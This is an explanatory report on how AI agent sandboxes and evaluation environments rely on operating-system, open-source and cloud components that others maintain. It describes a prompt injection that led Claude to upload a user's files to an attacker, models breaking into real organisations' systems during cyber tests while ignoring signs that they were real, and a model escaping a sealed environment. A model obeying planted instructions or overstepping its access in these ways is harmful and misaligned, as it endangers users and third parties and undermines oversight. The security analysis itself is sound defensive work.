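# AI safety controls that depend on infrastructure maintained by others for other purposes

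## What does it mean for an AI safeguard to rest on someone else's infrastructure?

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that limits what an AI system can do or output, or records its activity for review. AI developers write part of each safeguard and take the rest from operating systems, open-source libraries and cloud services. Other people maintain those parts, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI. A change or lapse in their work can therefore weaken a safeguard even if the AI developer has changed nothing.

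Coding agents are a good example of this arrangement. They let a language model write and test software by running commands on a real computer. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can switch on a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and processes that a program can reach. With the sandbox on, the agent can run most commands without asking the user first, so the sandbox replaces checks that users often didn't make very carefully. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 Anthropic engineering post, reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and that the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

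### One command, step by step

Suppose Claude Code is running on a Linux laptop with the sandbox on, and the model outputs a shell command to run a project's tests. Claude Code determines whether to run the command in the sandbox. If so, a wrapper called sandbox-runtime, which Anthropic also writes, turns the user's settings (which folders the command may write to, which it may not read) into arguments for another program, bubblewrap, and starts that program.

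Bubblewrap builds the confined space. It starts with an empty file system, adds only the folders listed in its arguments, and cuts the command off from the machine's network. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then enforces these limits. It controls the disk, the memory and the network hardware. A running program, called a process, must go through the kernel to use nearly anything outside its own memory. Each request it makes to the kernel, such as a request to open a file, is a system call. When the tests try to open a file that bubblewrap left out, the kernel returns a "no such file" error.

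If the tests need to download something, their traffic passes through a relay, socat, to a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed hosts. An optional system-call filter, seccomp, blocks local sockets, a side channel between programs on the same machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and if a required part is missing, Claude Code by default runs the command without the sandbox.

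The parts also had to reach the laptop. Bubblewrap and socat come from a Linux distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu, whose packagers compile other people's source code into ready-to-install packages. The seccomp filter comes from npm, a package registry (a public collection of reusable code that programs can download). Anthropic offers Claude Code itself through its own installer, signed repositories for several distributions, and npm. Each of these routes relies on a release pipeline, the automated steps and credentials that turn source code into a published package.

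| Part | Its job | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Decides whether the command goes into the sandbox | Anthropic |
| sandbox-runtime | Writes the arguments for bubblewrap | Anthropic |
| Sandbox proxy | Allows or refuses each network host | Anthropic |
| bubblewrap | Builds the confined space | A small open-source project |
| Linux kernel | Enforces the boundary | Thousands of developers, many of them on company payrolls |
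| socat | Carries traffic to the proxy | Gerhard Rieger, its author |
| Distribution packages | Deliver the kernel, bubblewrap and socat | Packagers at Debian, Ubuntu and elsewhere |
| npm | Delivers the seccomp filter and, to some users, Claude Code | GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft |

Anthropic maintains three of the eight parts, but the list is incomplete because libraries use other libraries. A program also relies on these indirect, or transitive, dependencies, even if its developers never chose them. Bubblewrap, for example, needs libcap, a small library for handling Linux privileges, so anyone who installs the sandbox also relies on libcap's maintainers.

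### The trusted computing base

Security engineers call the sum of these parts the trusted computing base. The US standards institute NIST defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware. In other words, it is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. "Trusted" means only that if a component fails, the protection can fail with it.

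For a safeguard that receives regular updates, it makes sense to count the delivery chain along with the mechanisms that enforce the policy. The registry and the release pipelines determine which code does the enforcing, and a tampered package can undo a boundary as thoroughly as a kernel flaw. Read strictly, NIST's definition covers only the enforcing mechanisms, which would exclude npm because it enforces nothing while the tests run.

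An AI developer could realistically review only a small fraction of the code on which its sandbox depends. Debian's source page for bubblewrap lists about 4,500 lines of C code in version 0.11.0, while version 7.2 of the Linux kernel has over 43 million lines (Linux Pro Magazine, *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*, 2026). This comparison is rough and somewhat overstates the difference, because more than half of the kernel's code consists of drivers (Leemhuis, *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*), and a given laptop loads only a few of them.

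Anthropic's engineers chose this dependence. In their post, they write that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", citing an incident in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. An attacker's file carried hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The isolation around the agent worked as designed, but the company's own proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's address, which the product needs to function. Anthropic concludes that across its products the standard components held while its own additions failed.

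That is one company's reading of its own incidents, and "held" means only that none of those incidents came from a standard component. Standard components still have flaws, and bubblewrap's maintainers published fixes for two security flaws in 2026 alone. The reasoning is sound, though, because a kernel feature that attackers have probed for a decade is probably safer than a replacement that a small team wrote recently. A careful developer therefore ends up with a large trusted computing base and little control over it.

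Developers can change which components a safeguard depends on, but they cannot remove every dependency. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, usually sharing a kernel with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, running on software called a hypervisor. Anthropic uses a container for code that its chatbot runs on the company's servers, and it built Claude Cowork around a virtual machine. An agent that breaks the kernel inside the virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor to escape. But the hypervisor comes from Apple or Microsoft, and the safeguard now depends on it too.

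### Maintained for other purposes

Bubblewrap was developed from a helper program for Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications on Linux. Its introductory file lists Flatpak and two container tools as users, but no AI agents. According to Debian's notes on the package, the games platform Steam also uses bubblewrap to run some games with a predictable set of libraries.

Some of these uses require a barrier between an untrusted program and the machine, while others only require rearranging the files that a program sees. The maintainers therefore decline to promise any particular level of protection. In the security policy on the project page, they call bubblewrap a toolkit for constructing sandboxes. "Whatever program constructs the command-line arguments for bubblewrap", they write, is responsible for defining its own security model and choosing arguments that achieve it. They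 kept this wording when they revised the page in 2026.

Simon McVittie, a bubblewrap maintainer who works for the software consultancy Collabora and contributes to Debian, wrote in *README, SECURITY* that a caller that picks unsuitable arguments will not get the protection it wants, "but this is not a bubblewrap vulnerability". In a 2017 case cited in bubblewrap's security policy, an application inside Flatpak's sandbox could send fake keystrokes to the terminal that launched it, and the terminal would execute them outside the sandbox. The maintainers attribute this flaw to Flatpak. According to bubblewrap's README, the caller has to guard against it with either a system-call filter or one of bubblewrap's options.

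In Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic's wrapper has the role that Flatpak had, and an early version of it had the same type of bug. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that the wrapper did not properly enforce the network boundary when the user had listed no allowed hosts. Bubblewrap was not at fault, and Anthropic released the fix.

The same split appears when the flaw is in bubblewrap itself. In *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, McVittie (August 2026) announced that every earlier version could create files outside the sandbox. An attacker who prepared the folder used as the sandbox's base could plant a link in it that redirected a new file onto the real system. The notice describes the danger for Flatpak and for "other app frameworks that work in a similar way", and adds that the risk depends on how each calling program uses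 bubblewrap. It doesn't mention coding agents, which routinely work in folders full of code downloaded from strangers. Each agent's developer has to work out whether that agent was exposed.

McVittie and his colleagues were not negligent, since they cannot know what arguments every caller passes, and they published the flaw, the fix and the conditions under which it matters. But they have no safety mandate, meaning an accepted duty to keep a component fit for use in AI safeguards, and nobody asked them to take one on. The same is true of the maintainers of socat, whose manual, *socat(1)*, describes it as a "Multipurpose relay". Bubblewrap is upstream, meaning the project that makes the component, and Anthropic is downstream, meaning it builds on that component. Anthropic is responsible for the safeguard, but the power to change the component lies with bubblewrap's maintainers.

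Companies that build and sell AI safeguards, such as filters for a model's output, have taken on a duty to the buyer, who can complain or leave. These products raise the same problem only where they too run on general-purpose parts.

### Four ways to fail

Maintainers may change or withdraw a feature that a safeguard depends on. Until 2026, an administrator could install bubblewrap in setuid mode, which gives a program full administrator rights no matter who starts it. Some older or specially hardened kernels required this. In April, McVittie (2026) disclosed a flaw in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* that let a local attacker misuse those rights, and announced that the next release would refuse to run in that mode. That release, 0.12.0, is also the only one with the August fix, so anyone still using setuid mode had to either stop using it or go without the fix. Few people were affected, since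 most distributions had abandoned the mode years earlier, and the maintainers gave sensible reasons. The change can also come from a third party. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy has stopped bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs, so users of Claude Code's sandbox have to add an exception by hand.

Infrastructure can decay without anyone deciding to abandon it. Flaws go unrepaired or the code stops working on newer systems because the people who would have fixed it are busy or gone. The parts of a single sandbox differ enormously in how many people work on them. Linux 7.2 had 2,652 contributing developers in one release cycle, according to BayLibre, an engineering firm that contributes to the kernel. For version 6.19, Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 2,141 contributors, 333 of them first-time. Bubblewrap, by contrast, had received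 548 changes from 67 people in its whole history, according to the 2025 tally in ecosyste.ms' *github.com/containers/bubblewrap*. Socat depends largely on one man. Having few contributors does not prove neglect, since a program of 4,500 lines needs far less care than one of 43 million, and bubblewrap's maintainers clearly do respond to reports. But one person's illness or new job can matter a great deal to such a project.

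In a takeover from inside, someone earns a maintainer's rights and then abuses them, as in the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems. This is hard to detect because an authorised person publishes the release through the normal channel, so nothing about it is forged.

Outsiders can get a similar result by stealing a password or an access token and publishing a release in the maintainers' name. Packages with frequent releases and many users are more attractive targets. In spring 2026, ecosyste.ms' listing *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* showed 45 versions of Anthropic's wrapper in about six months and some 342,000 downloads in the latest month. Signatures can reveal some tampering. For Claude Code itself, Anthropic publishes a signed list of checksums (short fingerprints of each file) so users can detect a copy altered after release. But the checksums will still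 match if an attacker altered the program before Anthropic's pipeline signed it.

The remedies for these failures can conflict. A developer who stays on one known version of bubblewrap has some protection against a hijacked release but would have missed the August 2026 fix.

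## Which operating-system features confine AI agents, and who maintains them?

Competing coding agents use largely the same parts for their sandboxes. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, on macOS. Bubblewrap relies on Linux kernel features, chiefly namespaces and seccomp. Such features are called operating-system primitives because developers build larger protections out of them.

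### Namespaces

Processes on a Linux machine normally share the same view of its files, network connections and running programs. A namespace gives a group of processes a separate view of one of these resources. A program requests a namespace through a system call, and the processes it starts afterwards inherit that view.

A mount namespace has its own list of which folders and disks appear where. Programs inside the namespace can't open a folder that is missing from the list, and if the list marks a folder as read-only, the kernel blocks every write to it. A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, so the programs inside can connect to one another but not to the outside. A process-ID namespace hides the programs running elsewhere on the machine.

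Creating most namespaces takes administrator rights, but an ordinary user can create a user namespace. The user's process has an administrator's powers inside that namespace and none outside it, so a coding agent can set up its sandbox without an administrator password. User namespaces also let ordinary users reach kernel code that only administrators could reach before, which is why Ubuntu restricts them.

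Kernel developers built namespaces mainly for containers, and no single team maintains all of them. In August 2020, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed listing himself and Eric Biederman as maintainers of namespaces. Biederman replied that most of the namespace work had become part of other kernel subsystems (quoted in Kees Cook's reply, 2020). Brauner was still fixing the shared namespace code in November 2025, according to the Linux kernel change log. In 2020 he used an ubuntu.com email address, which suggests that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, paid for the work at the time.

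### Seccomp

Seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make. The process, or the program that launches it, gives the kernel a small filter. Before carrying out a system call, the kernel runs the filter on the call's number and arguments. Depending on the result, it allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. Child processes inherit the filter and cannot remove it.

A seccomp filter cannot block access to particular files by name, because a program passes a file name to the kernel as a memory address, and the filter can read the address but not the text stored there. Sandboxes therefore use seccomp for broad prohibitions, such as blocking all new network connections, and use other mechanisms to control access to particular files.

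Andrea Arcangeli wrote the first version of seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that restricts system calls, in 2005 so that people could rent out spare processor time to strangers. That version allowed only four system calls. Will Drewry of Google added programmable filters in 2012, and Google's Chrome browser became a major user. An older edition of the kernel's maintainers list has Kees Cook as the maintainer, with two reviewers. In 2020, Cook had an email address at Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

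### Landlock

Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict its own access to files and network ports. The program first names the kinds of access it wants to control, such as writing files or opening TCP connections, and Landlock denies all of them by default. The program then adds exceptions, for example permission to read everything under `/usr`. It gives up the ability to gain privileges by starting other programs, then applies the rules to itself. As Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, the kernel's manual for the feature, the program can add more restrictions later but can never lift existing ones. Its child processes inherit its restrictions.

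Landlock has two limits that matter for agents. First, its network rules apply to ports rather than hosts, so it can allow all traffic to port 443, the usual port for secure websites, but cannot distinguish a package registry from an attacker's server. Second, the permissions granted within one set of rules add up, so if one rule makes a project folder writable, another rule in the same set cannot make a subfolder read-only. Coding agents often need a read-only subfolder because a project's `.git` folder can contain scripts that run later, outside the sandbox.

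The available rules also depend on the kernel version. Salaün recommends that programs check the version and drop any restriction that the running kernel does not support, so the same program may be less confined on an older kernel. In October 2026, Salaün added Linux kernel rules that limit which namespaces a confined process may create or join.

Mickaël Salaün created Landlock as a general tool for limiting the damage from faulty or malicious programs. He still maintains it, and his 2024 patch to the kernel's maintainers list added one reviewer, Günther Noack, who has a Google email address. The copyright lines in Landlock's Linux kernel documentation name Salaün, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and Microsoft, which suggests that ANSSI and Microsoft paid for parts of the work.

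The kernel's maintainers list gives Landlock the status "Supported", which means that someone is paid to look after the code. The kernel has thousands of contributors, but far fewer know any one of these features well. In 2024, the list named two people for Landlock and three for seccomp. Other developers also send fixes, so these numbers understate the available help, but few people have the final say.

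### Bubblewrap and socat

Bubblewrap combines these kernel features into a single command. It creates a new mount namespace with an empty file system held in memory, then attaches each folder as either writable or read-only. Other arguments add more namespaces or load a seccomp filter. Bubblewrap also sets a kernel flag that prevents programs inside the sandbox from gaining privileges, then starts the requested command.

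Any file or socket made available inside a sandbox can become a way out of it. The bubblewrap maintainers cite the socket for D-Bus, a message system that desktop programs and system services use to communicate. A sandboxed program that can reach this socket can ask a service outside the sandbox to run commands for it. Whoever sets up the sandbox therefore has to know what each available file or socket can do.

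Bubblewrap became a separate project from Flatpak in 2016. Ecosyste.ms counted 152 open bubblewrap issues in May 2025, which may include feature requests and questions as well as bugs. Collabora employs Simon McVittie, who works on bubblewrap, but it is unclear how much of that work the company funds.

A sandbox with its own network namespace also needs some way to reach approved websites. Claude Code connects to Anthropic's proxy through a Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file, so bubblewrap can attach it like any other file. Programs such as npm connect to a network address rather than a file, so socat links the two, copying data in both directions without filtering it. It is unclear whether anyone pays socat's author, Gerhard Rieger, to maintain it.

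### Seatbelt

Seatbelt enforces a written policy called a profile. The command `sandbox-exec` starts a program under a profile, and the kernel then checks the operations of the program and its child processes against that profile. Unlike a mount namespace, Seatbelt leaves the program's view of the disk unchanged and blocks individual operations.

Apple's profile language is based on Scheme, a programming language that puts every expression in parentheses. A profile for a coding agent might start with `(deny default)`, which forbids everything the profile does not mention. The line `(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))` makes one project writable, and a later `deny` line can protect the `.git` folder inside it. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* contains a simplified Codex profile with this structure. Vaughan also notes that Seatbelt cannot filter by domain name.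 Claude Code handles this by allowing sandboxed programs to connect only to its proxy.

Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 to confine system services on the Mac, and later built the sandbox for App Store apps on it. Apple maintains Seatbelt itself and doesn't publish how many engineers work on it. It has marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated, but the agents still depend on that command.

The difference between mounts and profiles affects which files are protected. Anthropic offers a separate tool, sandbox-runtime, that wraps a whole program rather than single commands. According to Anthropic, the macOS version checks protected paths at each write, so it also protects code repositories that the agent creates during the session. The Linux version lists protected paths only once, at launch, so it does not cover repositories created later.

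Mounts also require a path that already exists. So to stop a command from creating a protected file that does not exist yet, Claude Code places an empty read-only file at that path while the command runs. Anthropic warns that these placeholders remain if the session ends abruptly and can then prevent Claude Code from saving its own settings.

### How the products combine them

Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, subject to Claude Code's own permission rules. Hooks (commands that users attach to certain events) and local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other software, also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore advises users who run the agent unattended to put the entire program inside a container, a virtual machine or sandbox-runtime. The sandbox doesn't work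 on native Windows, so users there need WSL2, Microsoft's Linux system for Windows.

Codex's sandbox is on by default. In Codex's normal mode, commands can write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In November 2025, the Linux sandbox consisted of Landlock and seccomp (Simon Willison's Weblog, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, 2025). OpenAI copied bubblewrap's source code into Codex in February 2026, and by April bubblewrap was the default.

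According to OpenAI's technical notes for *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex currently uses bubblewrap to mount the whole disk as read-only, then the project folder on top as writable, and then `.git` and Codex's own settings folder on top of that as read-only again. Mounts can be nested like this, whereas Landlock's exceptions can only add permissions. OpenAI has kept Landlock as an older alternative, but Codex still uses bubblewrap for policies with protected folders that Landlock cannot express.

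Codex then adds separate user and process-ID namespaces, a network namespace when the policy restricts network access, and a seccomp filter for network calls. If an administrator routes traffic through a proxy, Codex uses OpenAI's own relay where Claude Code uses socat. Once the relay is running, seccomp stops the command from opening new Unix sockets.

Codex uses the computer's installed copy of bubblewrap if it finds one and its bundled copy otherwise. It ignores any copy in the current working folder, so a downloaded project cannot substitute a fake. OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide recommends installing the distribution's package, which means relying on the distribution's packagers to supply bubblewrap. Using the bundled copy reduces that reliance, but OpenAI then has to add bubblewrap's security fixes to Codex.

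Windows had no comparable feature when OpenAI began building a Windows sandbox. David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why his team rejected the existing options. AppContainer, the native sandbox for Windows apps, suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run almost any tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the user's real files and tools, and it isn't available in the Home edition of Windows. The team also considered marking the project folder as low-trust, but that would have let every other low-trust program write there.

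OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex creates an artificial identity and gives it permission to write to the project folder. Codex runs each command with a restricted token, an object that limits what a process may do. Windows allows a write only if it passes two permission checks, one against the user account and one against the token's restricted identities.

Blocking network access was harder. The first prototype set environment variables that pointed network tools to a dead address, but any program could ignore them. Windows Firewall could block traffic reliably, but it could not apply a rule only to processes with the restricted token. OpenAI therefore created two additional Windows accounts, only one of which has its outbound traffic blocked, and runs each command under the account that fits the policy. Setting up the accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights.

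Microsoft has since started to build containment specifically for agents. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let Windows enforce policies that developers write. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, already uses MXC to confine the code it generates. Microsoft owns the operating system and says MXC is meant for agents, so it comes closer to having a safety mandate than any other maintainer discussed here. However, the June 2026 release was an early preview.

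On Linux and macOS, MXC depends on the same parts as its competitors. Microsoft lists bubblewrap as the default on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Code changes from September 2026, collected by Navigara, add MXC to Codex on Windows. When Codex manages MXC's network access, the changes also make it reject a setting that blocks local network connections, because MXC cannot enforce that setting.

In early 2026, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also used Seatbelt on macOS, and it applied Landlock and seccomp directly on Linux. Google's GKE Agent Sandbox is a hosted service, and *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) groups it with services that run the agent's code in a container or virtual machine. The provider maintains most of the infrastructure for these services.

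### An example: installing a package

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to install a JavaScript library on a Linux laptop. The sandbox is on with its default settings, and Claude Code asks the user about new network hosts. The agent runs npm, which downloads the library and runs a malicious installation script that came with it.

| Attempted action | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| npm reads its settings in the home folder | Allowed | The mounts, which leave almost the whole disk readable |
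| npm contacts its registry | Allowed if the user approves the host | Anthropic's proxy |
| npm saves the library in the project folder | Allowed | A writable mount |
| npm saves a copy in its cache in the home folder | Refused unless the user has made that folder writable | A read-only mount |
| The script changes the shell's startup file in the home folder | Refused | A read-only mount |
| The script adds a command to `.git/hooks` in the project | Refused | A read-only mount over the protected path |
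| The script connects directly to an outside server | Refused | The network namespace, which has no route out |
| The script contacts an unapproved server through the proxy | Allowed only if the user approves the host | Anthropic's proxy |
| The script opens a Unix socket to a local service | Refused only if the optional filter is present | Seccomp |
| The script reads a private SSH key | Allowed | The mounts, unless the user has blocked that file |

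Refusing the cache write could make a harmless installation fail. Claude may then propose rerunning the command outside the sandbox, and if the user agrees, none of these limits will apply. Making the cache folder writable would solve the problem with much less risk.

The last row is the most worrying, because the script can read a secret and send it to any approved host that will accept it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file and network limits depend on each other. A compromised agent with open network access could send out the user's keys, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to regain network access. Users can tell Claude Code to hide particular credentials, but it has no built-in list of them.

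On macOS, Seatbelt would control file access and block direct connections, while the proxy would still check the hostnames. Codex would stop earlier under its default settings, because the user has to approve the network access that the download needs. It would also protect the whole `.git` folder, whereas Claude Code protects only parts of it so that the agent can save changes with Git.

### Who maintains the parts

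The funding entries for the Linux features below are partly inferences, because email addresses and copyright lines show who employed a developer at some point, but not who pays for the work today.

| Primitive | Safeguards that use it | Original purpose | Maintainers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Claude Code, Codex and MXC on Linux, through bubblewrap | Containers | Several kernel teams; Christian Brauner works on the shared code | Developers' employers, apparently including Canonical in 2020 |
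| Seccomp | Codex, Cursor; optional in Claude Code | Renting out processor time, later browsers | Kees Cook and two reviewers in an older list | Apparently Google in 2020 |
| Landlock | Cursor; older alternative in Codex | Letting programs restrict themselves | Mickaël Salaün and one reviewer in 2024 | Apparently ANSSI, Microsoft and Google at different times |
| Bubblewrap | Claude Code, Codex, MXC on Linux | Flatpak desktop apps | A small group including Simon McVittie | Collabora employs McVittie; otherwise unclear |
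| Socat | Claude Code on Linux | General network relay | Gerhard Rieger | Unclear |
| Seatbelt | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and MXC on macOS | Mac system services, later App Store apps | Apple engineers, number unpublished | Apple |
| Windows accounts, tokens and firewall | Codex on Windows | General access control | Microsoft engineers | Microsoft |
| MXC process isolation | Copilot CLI on Windows | AI agents | Microsoft engineers | Microsoft |

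## Which cloud services and network features do safeguards use?

Many agents and most tests of new AI models run on servers instead of a user's laptop. A server may run hundreds of agents at once, often for different customers and with nobody watching, so the sandbox has to protect the machine, the other customers and the company's internal network. AI developers build most of these sandboxes from features that cloud companies created to host websites and business software.

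### Isolating agents on a server

A typical case is Inspect, an open-source program that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, created for testing AI models. During a test, the model may output a shell command or a Python script. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect handles the request in its main process but usually runs the command in a separate, isolated environment. Otherwise the model could tamper with the program grading it.

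UK AISI has evaluators decide separately which tools the model gets, how strongly to protect the machine that runs the test (the host), and which other systems the model can reach over the network. A test of web research, for example, needs internet access, but evaluators can still strongly protect the host.

Several organisations now use the Inspect toolkit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and UK AISI reports that secure sandboxes were one of the reasons. AISI maintains Inspect as part of its safety mandate, but the sandboxes run on general-purpose software such as Docker and Kubernetes.

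Docker became popular in the 2010s for packaging server software to run the same on any machine. Its default runtime, runc, starts each container using the same namespaces and seccomp filters that coding agents use on a laptop. Containers normally share the host's kernel, which makes them lighter than virtual machines but less secure, as Catalyst Cloud's *Security* explains. A program that exploits a kernel flaw can escape its container and reach everything else on the host.

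gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Google developed it to run its cloud customers' code and released it as open source in 2018. It is an ordinary program, so it runs in "user space", without the real kernel's privileges, but it reimplements much of Linux. When an agent's script tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* notes that gVisor handles most system calls this way, so the script has little direct contact with the host's kernel. An attacker would typically need one flaw to take over gVisor and another to get from there into the host. The drawbacks are that programs making many system calls run more slowly and that some Linux features are missing. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it uses gVisor for some higher-risk research tasks.

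Firecracker gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Amazon built it for Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of customers' code, and released it publicly in 2018. Firecracker leaves out nearly all the hardware that ordinary virtual machines simulate, such as graphics cards and USB ports. This removes code that an attacker could exploit and lets a machine start in about an eighth of a second. Firecracker still relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, so the host's kernel remains in the trusted computing base.

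Google designed gVisor and Amazon designed Firecracker to contain code from strangers, and their own cloud businesses depend on these tools. That makes both a better fit for agents than bubblewrap, whose maintainers promise no particular level of protection. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* now recommends gVisor for AI workloads, as well as for services that run untrusted code.

Kubernetes manages containers across many machines. Google released it in 2014, and an open-source foundation now hosts it. An operator can switch a group of containers to gVisor with one line of configuration. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes an extension for long-running agents that uses this setting. Like Microsoft's MXC, the extension is meant for agents but relies on other software for isolation. Its developers also provide a rule that rejects sandboxes with unsafe settings. The rule covers every container in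 the group, including helpers that run before the main program, because the Kubernetes project warns that an attacker could hide a looser setting there.

Kubernetes also lets operators restrict network traffic. A network policy selects containers by their labels and lists the connections they may make or receive. If no policy applies to a container, all its traffic is allowed, as hoop.dev's *Locking Down Kubernetes Sandboxes with Network Policies* points out. Kubernetes only stores the policy, and a separate network plugin has to enforce it. If the plugin does not support policies, as some don't, Kubernetes accepts the policy without an error but all traffic is still allowed.

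### Limiting credentials and outbound traffic

An agent can do damage without escaping its container by misusing the access it was given. Cloud permissions limit that access. Each request to a cloud service carries an identity, and the provider refuses the request unless a rule allows that identity to perform that operation. For example, if an agent summarises error logs, a company could give it an identity that can only read the folder containing those logs, with credentials that expire after an hour. Someone who hijacked the agent could read the logs for up to an hour but could not open the customer database.

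Cloud providers designed this permission system for employees and for conventional software, which mostly does the same thing each time. The rules restrict operations regardless of intent, so an agent permitted to update customer records can also update them wrongly.

Permissions also depend on network rules. Programs in the cloud often get their credentials from a metadata server, an internal service at a fixed address. gVisor does not stop a program from contacting that address, because the request is ordinary network traffic. Google Cloud therefore advises customers who use one of its identity features to block the address with a network policy.

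A safer design keeps credentials out of the sandbox. The agent sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent can use the credential for approved requests but cannot copy it.

The same proxy can control where the agent connects, as Anthropic's does for Claude Code on a laptop. On a server, a network policy blocks every route except the one to the proxy. Common proxies include Squid, which dates from the 1990s and stores copies of web pages to save bandwidth, and Envoy, which the ride-hailing company Lyft wrote to connect its own services.

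When a connection is encrypted, a proxy can normally read the hostname but not the content, so it cannot distinguish a download from an upload to the same site. To inspect the content, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the operator must install a special certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the decryption.

### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The security company Irregular ran the test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and writes that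 neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July. An Irregular spokesperson said the company's own investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The models were wrongly assumed to have no internet access. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that they broke through any isolation software. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported a different kind of failure, in which its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment. Anthropic has not said which setting was wrong, so the error could have been in a network policy, a firewall or something else.

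Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. This made the network boundary far more important than it would be in a released product. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

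Anthropic also took some time to find out which tests had been online. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found more runs with internet access that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. The same partner had built all four tests. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

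In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be correct, since the open connection made the harm possible and the models' behaviour made it worse. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

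Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to block internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the model, the access keys stay outside the environment, and the partner has to verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants prompts to contain instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment that could be false.

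Like Irregular, Anthropic had configuration errors. When it checked its recent tests, it found several errors that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The UK AISI reported a separate incident in August, but in that case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Proving what code is running

Anthropic relied on another company's description of a machine that Anthropic did not control. Remote attestation can replace part of that trust with evidence from the hardware. It would probably not have caught the open connection, because it covers the software loaded on a machine, not the network around it. AI safeguards use attestation mainly to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

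Attestation is part of confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's software cannot read it. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Recent Nvidia AI chips offer similar protection. Chipmakers developed the technology largely for customers such as banks, which wanted to rent computers without exposing their data to the provider.

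An AI developer that runs its model in someone else's data centre can store the weights there in encrypted form and keep the decryption key. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software. The developer sends a random number, and the processor returns a report containing the number and the fingerprint, signed with a key that belongs to that chip. The developer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number matches (which rules out an old report) and that the fingerprint belongs to approved software. It sends the decryption key only if all three checks pass. In 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) published a design along these lines for protecting weights and user data.

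A valid report shows which software is running but not that the software is safe, because the approved version may have a bug.

Chip vendors also exclude some attacks from their security guarantees. According to AMD's 2020 white paper, SEV-SNP does not protect against active tampering with the memory chips or against several side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from things like timing. It also does not guarantee that the virtual machine will run, since the host can always switch it off.

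In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys and produced false attestation reports that passed verification. Intel and AMD responded that their protections do not cover physical attacks of this type.

Confidential computing helps protect against a hacker who has taken over the cloud provider's software, or a curious administrator working remotely. It offers much less protection against someone who can open the server. A government trying to steal model weights might well be able to recruit such a person, so AI developers still depend on the data centre's guards and locks.

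### Cryptography that every safeguard shares

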